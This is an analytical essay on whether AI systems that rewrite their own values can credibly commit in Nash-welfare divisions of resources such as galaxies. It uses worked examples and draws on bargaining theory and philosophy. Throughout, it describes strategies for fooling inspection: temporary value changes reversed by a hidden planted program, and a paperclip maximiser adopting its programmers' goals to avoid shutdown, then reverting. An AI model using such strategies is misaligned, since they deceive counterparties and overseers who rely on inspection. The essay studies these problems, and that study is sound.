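# Reversible and Temporary Value Changes and the Credibility of Self-Modification

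## Dividing resources by values, and what makes a value change credible

An AI system that can rewrite its own software may also be able to rewrite its values. This matters when several parties divide resources by a procedure that takes each party's values into account. A party that changes its values before the division changes what it receives, and if it can change them back afterwards, it may end up with both a larger share and its old values. The other parties therefore have reason to doubt that a change of values will last, and an agent that does intend to keep its new values must convince them that it will.

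Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are about to divide two distant clusters of galaxies. A values inhabited planets, and the inner cluster is richer in suitable ones, so out of 100 points A puts 60 on the inner cluster and 40 on the outer. B values computation, for which the outer cluster is far better, so it puts 10 points on the inner cluster and 90 on the outer. The natural split gives A the inner cluster and B the outer. But shortly before the division, A modifies itself to value computation as well as planets, and now puts 20 points on the inner cluster and 80 on the outer. Under a standard rule for dividing goods, explained below, A now gets the whole inner cluster and three eighths of the outer one. B loses three eighths of what it would have had, even though A has not lied about its values.

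The numbers are invented, but people have seriously proposed divisions of this kind. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a bargain in which one group shapes the Milky Way as it likes and another takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both could get nearly everything they want, because they value different places. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) says AI systems might bargain over things such as computing power and the written specification of a successor they train jointly.

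### Utility functions and the Nash product

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a paperclip maximiser, a common example in writing on AI safety, the number is how many paperclips exist. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that economists mostly take an agent's utility function as given and unchangeable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) The economists' assumption fails for an agent that can modify its own utility function.

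A division rule is a procedure that turns the parties' values into shares of the resources. Picking the division with the largest total utility fails because a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten leaves A's preferences unchanged, but A would then get nearly everything under this rule.

The mathematician John Nash avoided this problem in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can gain by cooperating, and measured each one's utility from the point where they fail to agree. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Nash derived the product from a few requirements: no other agreement may leave both people better off, people in symmetrical positions must gain equally, and removing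 options they would not have chosen must not change the result. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

Nash's idea becomes the Maximum Nash Welfare rule when it is applied to a stock of goods and every party starts with nothing. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain the rule's appeal in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*. Under this rule, no party prefers another's share to its own, each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own valuation, and no other division would make one party better off without making another worse off.

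For the galaxies, the rule gives these results:

| A's values when the rule is applied | Points on inner / outer cluster | A's share | Worth to A, by those values | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 40 | All of inner | 60 | 90 |
| Adopted | 20 / 80 | All of inner, 3/8 of outer | 50 | 56.25 |

Bei and colleagues note that the rule divides resources as a market would if everyone had the same income, which explains why A gets more by caring less about the inner cluster. Suppose A and B each have one unit of money. With A's original values, A spends everything on the inner cluster and B spends everything on the outer one, so each cluster costs 1. After the change, neither wants the inner cluster much, so its price falls to 0.4 and the price of the outer cluster rises to 1.6. A buys the whole inner cluster for 0.4 and spends the remaining 0.6 on three eighths of the outer one.

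By A's original values, that larger share is worth 75 points (60 for the inner cluster plus three eighths of the outer cluster's 40), compared with 60 without the change. But this holds only if A eventually uses the galaxies for inhabited planets, which it would do after changing its values back.

### A lie, a lasting change and a temporary one

A could have reached the same division by keeping its original values and falsely reporting 20 and 80. Game theorists have studied such misreports for decades. Kibris (2002) describes a simple form under the Nash rule. When everyone knows how each agent ranks the outcomes, each agent does best to declare the least concave utility function it can, which means pretending to have little fear of risk.

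*Lying in negotiations* argues that a liar who knows an honest party's utility function can get any outcome that the rule would have chosen for that party and some possible partner, because the liar need only claim to be that partner. Bei and colleagues show that under the Maximum Nash Welfare rule, a misreport can at most double the liar's utility. The results are compatible because the first lets the liar claim any utility function, while the second requires values that add up piece by piece, as the points for the galaxies do. The limit of two should also apply to an agent that changes its values and then changes them back, because the rule receives the same numbers either way. This is an inference from their theorem, which covers only false reports.

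One remedy in *Lying in negotiations* is to find out what the other party really values by examining its code, history and reactions. This works against a lie, at least if the inspector can read the values. For example, if A reports values of 20 and 80 but the inspector finds 60 and 40, the inspector has detected the lie.

If A really changes its values, with no way back, the inspector correctly finds 20 and 80. The inspector's finding is the same, and still correct, if A changes its values only until the division is over. A better inspection of A's values would not help, because at that moment there may be no difference in them to find. Questioning A might not help either, because A might sincerely promise to keep its new values and be wrong. Miller and colleagues observe that an agent with adopted values would not wish to return to its old ones, so the return would have to be involuntary,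 perhaps through a hidden program that the agent had planted before the change.

The evidence may also be outside A. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, raises this problem even for agents that have made themselves easy to read. Someone could thoroughly inspect the agent's internals after it modified itself and still not know whether it had first changed something in its surroundings.

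A's history might show that its values used to be different, in which case the rule could use the original values and ignore every later change. This would remove the incentive to change values for a bigger share, but it would treat agents with lasting changes rather badly. An A that now values the inner cluster at 20 points out of 100 and the other at 80, and always will, would receive only the inner one. It would lose the guarantee of at least half that makes the rule attractive. There is a fair case for counting lasting changes, but a much weaker one for counting a change that disappears once the galaxies have been handed out. A rule that treats the two differently needs some way to tell them apart.

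### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on the human version of this problem. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he would pay no more than $16,000. Because true claims are easier to prove than false ones, Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing from the lower price.

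The buyer does better by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000 the house would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. The bet works because the buyer cannot take it back and the seller knows about it. If the seller can find the third party and pay him to release the buyer, the buyer loses his advantage.

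Schelling used "commitment" to mean giving up some later freedom of choice in a way that the other side can see. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe it, given what the committed party wants and is able to do. An agent can bind itself completely but have no way to show it, so a binding commitment is not always credible. DiGiovanni defines credibility relative to the particular agents who must believe the commitment, and he counts changes to an agent's values as commitments. To keep his model simple, he assumes that every commitment in it is fully credible, but when a change of values might be temporary, its credibility is in dispute.

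A closely resembles Schelling's buyer. A lasting change of values is like moving the business, because it makes the claim true and whoever makes the change has to live with it. Schelling did not consider the temporary change, which is like moving the business, buying the house for $16,000 and then moving the business back. The buyer can prove his claim at the time of the sale, so he persuades the seller just as Schelling expected, but the claim stops being true after the sale.

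### Omohundro's condition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent deciding whether to change its values judges the change by the values it has now, and it will usually do less to further those if it adopts different ones.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself in a way that makes the agent want to change it. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. The third exception, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits to Carl Shulman, concerns other agents. A system might change its utility function so that it wants revenge, even at great harm to itself, and then reveal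 the change to a possible attacker. An attacker who believes it may stay away, which leaves the system better off by its original values.

Miller and colleagues extend the idea to promises and haggling. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has changed its values so that it cannot bear a share under 80 per cent. The other will probably settle for $20, but if both have made this change, both get nothing. They add that a change made for such reasons requires that other agents can at least partly observe it.

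Omohundro had put the requirement more strongly, writing that for the strategy to work, "the agent's revelation of its utility must be believable to the opponent". He conceded that this brings further complications. One is how long the opponent must go on believing. An attacker cares whether the agent has a taste for revenge while an attack is possible, and doesn't mind if it fades later. But in a division of resources, the counterparty gives something up at the start, and A's later values determine what happens to it.

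B therefore needs to know whether A's values have changed and whether they will stay changed. Inspecting A helps answer the first question but is little help with the second, because whether the change lasts depends on A's later choices and on anything that A, or anyone else with access to A, has prepared outside the part B can see.

How much B cares whether A's change lasts depends on the bargain. In the two-cluster example, B loses the same part of the outer cluster whether or not A changes back. B would still want only lasting changes to count, because A would then have to spend its galaxies on its adopted values and would often have no reason to adopt them. B has a more direct stake when it makes a concession because of what A now values. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that adopts its programmers' wishes as a goal so that they will not switch it off. If its old values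 return once it is too powerful to stop, the programmers lose everything they expected in return for leaving it on.

The answer also matters to the changed agent. Miller and colleagues note that if the others fear a reversal, they trust the change less, and it is worth less to the agent that made it. So even if A has changed permanently, it loses some of the benefit when others suspect the change is temporary.

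If the resources are distant galaxies, B would have to determine whether A's value change will last before they are divided. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, which makes punishment very hard. It would be even harder to notice A returning to its old values inside galaxies it already owns.

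## When a temporary value change pays

How much an agent gains from temporarily changing its values depends on how much the division rule responds to the change and how likely the original values are to return. The worked examples below are the author's own and use invented numbers.

### How far the division moves

Suppose A and B are dividing some near galaxies and some far ones. Out of 100 points, A puts 60 on the near galaxies and 40 on the far ones, and B does the reverse. The Nash product is largest when A takes everything near and B takes everything far, which gives each of them 60 points.

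Before the division, A modifies itself to put 45 points on the near galaxies and 55 on the far ones. It still gets all the near ones, since B cares even less about them, but it now also gets a fraction x of the far ones. A's share is worth 45 + 55x by its adopted values, and B's share is worth 60(1 − x) by B's values. The product of these two amounts is largest when 55(1 − x) = 45 + 55x, so x is 1/11. A's share is now worth 60 + 40/11, or about 63.6 points, by its original values, while B's falls to 54.5.

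A condition that Bei and colleagues use confirms the result. A party may hold part of a good only if no other party has a higher ratio of the good's value to the value of its own whole share. For the far galaxies, this ratio is 1.1 for both A (55/50) and B (60/54.5), so the two can split them. For the near galaxies, it is 0.9 for A and 0.73 for B, so A keeps them all.

Other changes by A would have had quite different effects:

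| A's points on near / far | A receives | Worth to A's original values | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | All near | 60 | 60 |
| 50 / 50 | All near | 60 | 60 |
| 45 / 55 | All near, 1/11 of far | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| 41 / 59 | All near, 9/59 of far | 66.1 | 50.8 |
| 39 / 61 | 5/6 of far | 33.3 | 50 |

A gains nothing by moving from 60 to 50 points on the near galaxies. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) explains that, under this rule, raising or lowering a losing bid has no effect on the division. A's bid for the far galaxies is a losing one until A wants them more than the near ones. After that, A gains more as its adopted values approach B's, up to a limit of about 66.7 points. But if A goes even slightly past B's values, it has the stronger preference for the far galaxies. It then gets most of those and none of the near ones, which is little more than half of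 what it would have had if it had not changed its values at all.

So A needs to know B's values fairly precisely. A commenter on *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls the same danger from a talk on cake-cutting, where a liar who misjudged the others' utilities could end up worse off. *Lying in negotiations* lists hiding B's values as one defence. That is harder if everyone must open their values to inspection, because an inspection that protects B from A's lies may also show A which values to adopt.

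### The chance of reversal

Let s0 be A's share without the change and s1 its share with it, both measured by A's original values. Let r be the chance of reversal, and let k be the worth to the original values of a unit of resources that A spends under its adopted ones. A unit spent under the original values counts as 1. The change pays if

s1[r + (1 − r)k] > s0.

If the change is certain to last, r is zero and the condition becomes k > s0/s1. In the example with 45 and 55 points, s0 is 60 and s1 is 63.6, so a lasting change is worthwhile only if k is above 0.94. Judged by A's original values, acting on the adopted values would have to be almost as good as acting on the original ones. If k were 0.5, the chance of reversal would have to be at least 89 per cent for the change to be worthwhile for A.

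Under the Maximum Nash Welfare rule, a misreport can at most double a party's utility, so s0/s1 is at least one half. Considering only the division, a lasting change therefore can't benefit the agent unless k is above one half. If the adopted values are worth nothing by the agent's original values, the change can benefit the agent only if it is more likely than not to be reversed. The limit may hold more widely, since *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same factor of two for the Nash product when voters divide a common budget among projects they approve of.

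Suppose A would get 0.5 of all the resources without changing its values and 0.6 with the change, and that k is 0.5. Suppose also that A adopts some of B's goals and would spend half its share on them, so B gains whatever A's original values lose. If the change lasts, A's original values get 0.3 and B gets 0.7. If the original values return, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4.

If the chance of reversal is r, A can expect 0.3 + 0.3r by its original values, which is more than 0.5 only if r is above 2/3. B can expect 0.7 − 0.3r, which is less than 0.5 in exactly those cases. If A and B agree on r, they will never both want this deal.

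They might agree if their beliefs differ. If A thinks reversal has a 90 per cent chance and B thinks it has a 20 per cent chance, A expects 0.57 and B expects 0.64, which add up to 1.21 although there is only 1 to divide. But A probably knows more than B about what A has prepared, so B should raise its estimate of the chance of reversal if A is willing to make the offer. B is also protected only if it can refuse, so it loses under a rule that automatically counts whatever values A has.

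### When both sides could gain

The result changes if A's adopted values favour projects that both sides like. Suppose each unit spent on these joint projects is worth 0.9 to A's original values and 0.9 to B. The shares are as before, so A gets 0.6 of the resources if it changes its values and 0.5 if it doesn't:

| | Worth to A's original values | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
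| The change lasts | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| A's original values return | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the change lasts, A's 0.6 is worth 0.54 to its original values. B also gets 0.54 from A's spending, on top of the 0.4 it holds. Both do better than they would without the change. Miller and colleagues describe such a bargain, in which a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, because each expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted.

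Judged by its original values, A would do even better if it later undid the change. B can expect 0.94 − 0.54r, so it accepts only if r is below about 0.81. If A can reverse the change and B expects it to, B refuses and both are left with 0.5. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would benefit from a deal but can't make it because one of them would have reason to break it later.

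The change lacks credibility here. Before the change, A should be willing to give up as much as 0.04 for a way to prove that its new values will last, and B should be willing to give up as much as 0.44. B could also pay A's share in instalments that stop if A changes back.

An example in *Strategic Choice of Preferences* (2010), by Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, shows the same problem within a single game. They study people who adopt a "persona", a set of preferences that binds them while they play, and who judge the result by their underlying preferences. One player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right, with these payoffs:

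| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 for the first player, 0 for the second | 6 for the first, 1 for the second |
| Down | 5 for the first, 5 for the second | 4 for the first, 6 for the second |

If both players pursue their own payoffs, the first plays up, the second plays right, and the second gets 1. But suppose the second player adopts a persona that picks left or right at random, and the first player can see this. The first player now does better by playing down, and the second gets 5.5 on average.

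A persona that vanished just before the second player's move would be even better for that player, who could then choose right and get 6. But a first player who expected this would choose up, and the second would again get only 1. In general, the persona has to last only until its owner has made the last move that the other player cares about. In joint projects, that last move is spending the resources, which could go on for a very long time after the division.

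### Inferring a planned reversal

B may be able to infer something about A's plans from the fact that A changed its values. A judged the change by its original values. If a lasting change would serve those values worse than no change, A must have expected something else, and an obvious possibility is that it planned to change back.

When A adopts some of B's goals, a lasting change reduces what A's original values get from 0.5 to 0.3. If A makes the change with nothing else to gain, it must think the chance of reversal is above 2/3, so B should refuse the deal. B can't infer this in the joint projects, because A's original values gain whether or not the change lasts. A would therefore make the change whether or not it planned to reverse it.

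How much B learns from seeing A make a losing change depends on how often agents make such changes for other reasons. Suppose B starts out thinking it equally likely that A has arranged a certain reversal and that A has no way back. If an agent with no way back would never make a losing change, B can be certain that A has arranged a reversal. If one in ten such agents would make the change anyway, B should put the chance of reversal at about 91 per cent. If half of them would, the chance is 67 per cent, at which B is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

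Miller and colleagues also suggest that an AI system might change its values to make its promises believable, deter blackmailers or avoid suspicion. If everyone knows that a system could make itself averse to lying, they will distrust one that hasn't. In a stranger example, a paperclip maximiser visibly comes to hate green paperclips so that its future enemies will make lots of them. Any of these benefits might make up for a loss in one division. If A's developers retrained it, A may not have chosen the change at all.

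B can also misjudge the change when its beliefs differ from A's. A might have overestimated the share it would get, or B might underestimate how well A's adopted values serve its original ones. B also needs to know A's original values to work out whether the change was a loss. Even if B reasons perfectly, it learns only what A expected when A made the change. If A hid a program to restore its old values, B would expect A to change back, but the program might fail.

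An agent that plans a reversal can also make B's inference useless by adopting values that would serve its original ones fairly well. It loses nothing by choosing such values, because it doesn't expect to use any of its share while it holds them. If the change raises its share from 0.5 to 0.6, any k above 5/6 makes the change look worthwhile even if it lasts. B would therefore catch mainly careless agents and those that can get the larger share only by adopting values very unlike their own.

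### Choosing the outcome

The gains so far have been modest because the rule and the form of the values limited them. Without such limits, an agent can gain far more by misstating its values. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, considers two parties who bargain under Nash's rule, with a default outcome if they fail to agree. An outcome is admissible if it is better than the default for both parties, and pure if it is definite rather than a lottery between several outcomes. He shows that either party, if it knows everyone's preferences, can force the rule to choose any admissible pure outcome by lying about its own.

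In the short proof, the liar picks the outcome it wants and lowers the utility it declares for every other admissible pure outcome until each appears worse for it than the default. Only the chosen outcome is still admissible, so the rule has to select it. Armstrong adds that because Nash's rule can select lotteries, the liar may need to lower the other utilities a lot. He also gives a version of the result for two other bargaining rules, with extra steps to keep the liar's declared utilities on the right scale.

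For example, suppose A and B can agree on one of three packages, and both get zero if they don't agree:

| Package | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 6 |
| Favours A | 9 | 1 |
| Favours B | 2 | 8 |

When A and B are both honest, the rule selects the even package, which has the largest product, 36. If A declares a value of −60 for every package except the one that favours A, the rule selects that one and B gets 1. A declaration of −1 would not be enough, because the rule would then choose a lottery that gave B a better chance.

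If B can verify A's values, this lie fails. But A can instead modify itself so that it really detests the even package and the one that favours B. Verification then confirms the same numbers A would have lied about, and the rule selects the same package. Once A's original values return, that package is worth 9 by those values. The same argument applies to any rule that depends only on the parties' current values and the available outcomes. Under such a rule, an agent can use a temporary, verified change to get whatever it could have got with an unchecked lie. Armstrong's result is about lies, so this claim about temporary changes is an inference from it. A commenter on his post comes close to the same idea, advising negotiators to treat every outcome that leaves them worse off as infinitely bad, "even if you need to self-modify and make it real".

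Another commenter objects that if all the players know each other's preferences, it doesn't matter what they claim. This is a good objection if Armstrong's result is read as being about lying, because a lie works only when the liar knows more than its victim. It is much weaker against a temporary value change, which works even if B knows A's present values perfectly.

A liar keeps its original values throughout, whereas A risks never getting them back. In the example with the three packages, s0 is 6 and s1 is 9. If staying with the adopted values would be worth nothing by A's original values, the change is worthwhile only when the chance of reversal is above 2/3.

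B might use the same trick. Armstrong notes that if both parties lie this way, they normally end up with the default, because no outcome still appears acceptable to both. Milder distortions can cancel out. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who divide several goods and may declare any increasing, concave utility function. He showed that even when both distort their utilities, they can reach a division that a market with equal incomes would produce from their true ones, with neither able to gain by changing its declaration alone. In the example of the near and far galaxies, both could adopt values of 50 and 50. If the rule breaks the tie by giving A the near galaxies and B the far ones, each gets 60 points by its original values, the same as if neither had changed.

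A division rule could also remove the motive for a temporary change. If nobody can gain from a misreport, nobody can gain from a temporary change either, and there is no need to find out whether anyone's values will last. However, *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that parties can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that treats them symmetrically and never selects an outcome when another would be better for both. Nobody gains by lying if a coin toss decides which party chooses everything, but in the galaxy example this gives each party only 50 points on average, compared with 60 under the Nash product.

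Bei and colleagues discuss a rule for dividing a fixed list of divisible goods under which no party can gain by misreporting its values. The rule achieves this by leaving some of the goods unallocated, and it guarantees each party only 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what it would get under the Maximum Nash Welfare rule. They also construct a less drastic rule for two parties, under which neither prefers the other's share and a misreport can raise a party's utility by at most a third. Under that rule, if keeping the adopted values would be worthless by the agent's original values, a temporary change could benefit the agent only if the chance of reversal were above 75 per cent.

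## Whether an agent would keep values it adopted for gain

Once the division is over, A has its larger share and no further use for the change that won it. But A would now use its adopted values to decide whether to return to its original ones, and by the adopted values, returning would be a loss.

Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against what it used to want, so a book lover has good reason to guard against such suggestions. By the same reasoning, a book burner that could turn itself back into a book lover would refuse, because it would expect fewer books to burn.

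Suppose A ends up with 0.6 of all resources and that, judged by its adopted values, a unit spent on its original values is worth half as much as a unit spent on the adopted ones. By that standard, A's share is worth 0.6 if A keeps its adopted values and 0.3 if it reverts. A should therefore be willing to give up as much as half its share to prevent a reversal.

### Which agents guard their present values

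Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, an agent moves in steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. It tries to get the highest expected value of

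u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …,

where u(1), u(2) and so on are the utilities of successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

For an agent that can change its utility function, this sum is ambiguous, because each step could be scored by the function the agent has now or by one it will have later. A "realistic" agent uses its present function for every step and foresees that a different function would make it act differently. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts its future actions as if no modification could affect them. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then.

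With the numbers above, and each utility function scaled so that a unit spent on its own aims counts as 1, the three agents would see A's choice after the division like this:

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the adopted values | Value of going back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.3 | Keeps its adopted values |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has no preference |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 0.6 | Prefers a third utility function that any outcome satisfies |

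Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess player that submits its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score, and it does so. A realistic chess player would not use the bug, because its future self would then no longer care about winning and would play worse.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only change itself into versions that also act optimally by its original utility function. It may still rewrite its software, for instance to compute faster, if this doesn't make its actions worse. The ignorant and hedonistic agents have no such guarantee, though neither has any special wish to return to its original values. An ignorant A might adopt almost any values by accident, and a hedonistic A would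 rather adopt values that are easy to satisfy. In either case, B couldn't count on A to spend its share as the values it adopted for gain recommend.

The theorem also requires that an agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. A division by values breaks this condition because A receives more if it changes its values than if it doesn't, so even a realistic agent can have reason to make the first change. Once A owns the resources regardless of its values, the condition holds again, and the theorem should apply to A with its adopted values as the starting point. That is an inference, since Everitt and colleagues do not discuss divisions, and it fails if someone keeps rewarding A for having particular values.

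Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time the failure occurs.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she is giving up something she needs to get one.

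The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals. Southan also grants in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and says that the argument is not a prediction of what AI systems will do. But the argument exposes a gap in B's reasoning if B relies only on A being rational. An agent can be very good at choosing means without judging the future by its present goals, so B needs to know how A evaluates its future as well as what A values.

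### Resolving to act differently

A might hope to get the larger share without changing its values, by sincerely resolving to use the resources in a way that B likes. In the joint-projects example, this would mean carrying out the projects, even though taking the larger share and spending it all on its original aims would serve A's values better.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows why such a resolution is hard even to form. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, you will receive the money by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

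Someone who plans at midnight to drop the intention in the morning doesn't intend to drink the toxin, so the scanner will find no such intention and the billionaire won't pay. Deciding that you really will drink it doesn't help either, because you know the night before that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that.

Kavka concludes that "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action", much as evidence constrains beliefs. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. He allows one exception, for people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they never release themselves from one, because they would still have a reason to drink in the afternoon.

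As in Kavka's toxin puzzle, A benefits from having the intention at one time, when the resources are divided, but must act on it later, when it spends them. If A foresees that it will prefer its original aims once it has the resources, it can't sincerely intend to carry out the joint projects. If A doesn't foresee this, it may sincerely intend to carry them out and realize only later that it prefers its original aims. B should therefore be wary of even a sincere intention, since A may have it only because it hasn't thought about what it will want after the division.

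In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire's contract forbids you from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention to drink, or from making outside arrangements that would give you a reason to drink, such as a legal agreement to give away all your money if you don't. A division rule that counts present values contains no such ban, and an AI system that can rewrite itself could change its intentions without outside help. If A changes its values so that it wants the joint projects for their own sake, it still has a reason to carry them out after the division, just as a person who had come to like the toxin would still have a reason to drink it after being paid.

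### A drug that wears off

A change can be real even if it is brief. Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* discusses a case he names after Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unable to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

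Parfit adds that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to prove he is mad by acting mad. He does so anyway, burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beating his children because he loves them. The change is real, the robber has good reason to believe in it, and it serves the man's original aims because it won't last. Parfit notes that if the man had to choose one state of mind for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over his gold.

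The robber knows that the drug will wear off, but that doesn't help him, because he needs the safe open before the police arrive. B is in a much worse position, because it needs A's new values to last well beyond the division.

Inspecting A's sincerity does little to show whether A will keep its new values. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A is lying about its values, has changed them temporarily, or has changed them permanently. If an inspection rules out lying, B should raise its estimate of the chance of a permanent change from one third to one half. A temporary change remains just as likely as a permanent one, because A would pass the inspection in either case.

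Parfit's case also shows how an agent's value change can be reversed even if the agent guards its new values. While the drug is working, the man might sincerely refuse an antidote. He becomes sane again anyway, because his recovery doesn't depend on what he wants at the time.

### Gauthier and Parfit on dispositions

A disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way, falls between an intention and a full change of values. A could keep its original values but make itself disposed to honour its agreements, including an agreement to carry out the joint projects. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that this can be enough. As Parfit explains the argument, Gauthier starts from people who care only about their own expected utility and who can all gain by exchanging promises. If someone would break a promise whenever doing so benefited him, others would leave him out of such agreements.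 It is better for him to be trustworthy, so that is the rational disposition to have. Gauthier then claims that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on, even when the act itself is worse for the person who does it.

An agent could instead seem trustworthy and break promises in secret. Gauthier answered that people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see their dispositions and will sometimes detect a pretence. How often others must detect it for trustworthiness to be the better choice depends on the stakes. In the joint projects example, judged by A's original values, a trustworthy A gets 0.54, while a pretender gets 0.6 if B believes it and 0.5 if B detects the pretence and refuses. Even if B always recognises genuine trustworthiness, being trustworthy is better for A only if B would detect a pretence more than 60 per cent of the time. Gauthier later gave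 up the claim that people could not deceive each other, though Parfit thinks his argument needs it.

Parfit grants translucency for the sake of argument but denies that it must be rational to act on a disposition whenever it was rational to acquire it. He imagines two people on a desert island. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and has enslaved the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, a sensible change because there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb demands a coconut and threatens to kill them both if he doesn't get it. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the former slave to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition.

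Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only while one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better on the whole. Parfit responds by changing the story so that ignoring threats once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The former slave has gained from the disposition on the whole, so under Gauthier's revised view he should still keep his coconut, even though he will be blown to pieces a few minutes before he would have been rescued.

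Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is beneficial at the time of acting. That answers the coconut example, but it gives up much of what Gauthier wanted to show about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break their word, unless they are negotiating another agreement at that moment.

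These views give different advice to an A that has the larger share, its original values and a disposition to carry out the joint projects:

| When it is rational to act on a disposition | What A should do after the division | Worth to A's original values |
|---|---|---|
| When one had good reason to acquire it (Gauthier's early view) | Carry out the joint projects | 0.54 |
| When acquiring it has been beneficial on the whole (Gauthier's revised view) | Carry out the joint projects | 0.54 |
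| When having it is beneficial now (the retreat Parfit suggests) | Spend everything on its original aims | 0.60 |
| When the act itself is expected to be best (the standard self-interest theory) | Spend everything on its original aims | 0.60 |

Gauthier's revised view protects B less well than the table suggests. If the joint projects turned out to be worth 0.8 per unit by A's original values instead of 0.9, A would get 0.48 from them, less than the 0.5 it would have had with no deal. A would then have no reason to think that the disposition had made it better off, so under the revised view it would no longer be bound to the projects.

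Gauthier also argued that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the actions it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the costly actions are unwelcome side effects of having it. In the division, B hands over the resources because of A's disposition at the time, so nothing A does afterwards can change whether the disposition worked.

Parfit seems to have the stronger argument about what is rational, but B mainly needs to know what A will do. If A firmly believed Gauthier's view, it would carry out the joint projects even if the view were wrong. Parfit accepts that such a belief might be useful, but points out that this would not make it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. An A that adopted Gauthier's view because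 it made deals possible might realize, once it had the resources, that the view's usefulness did not make it true, and stop believing it.

### What each gives the counterparty

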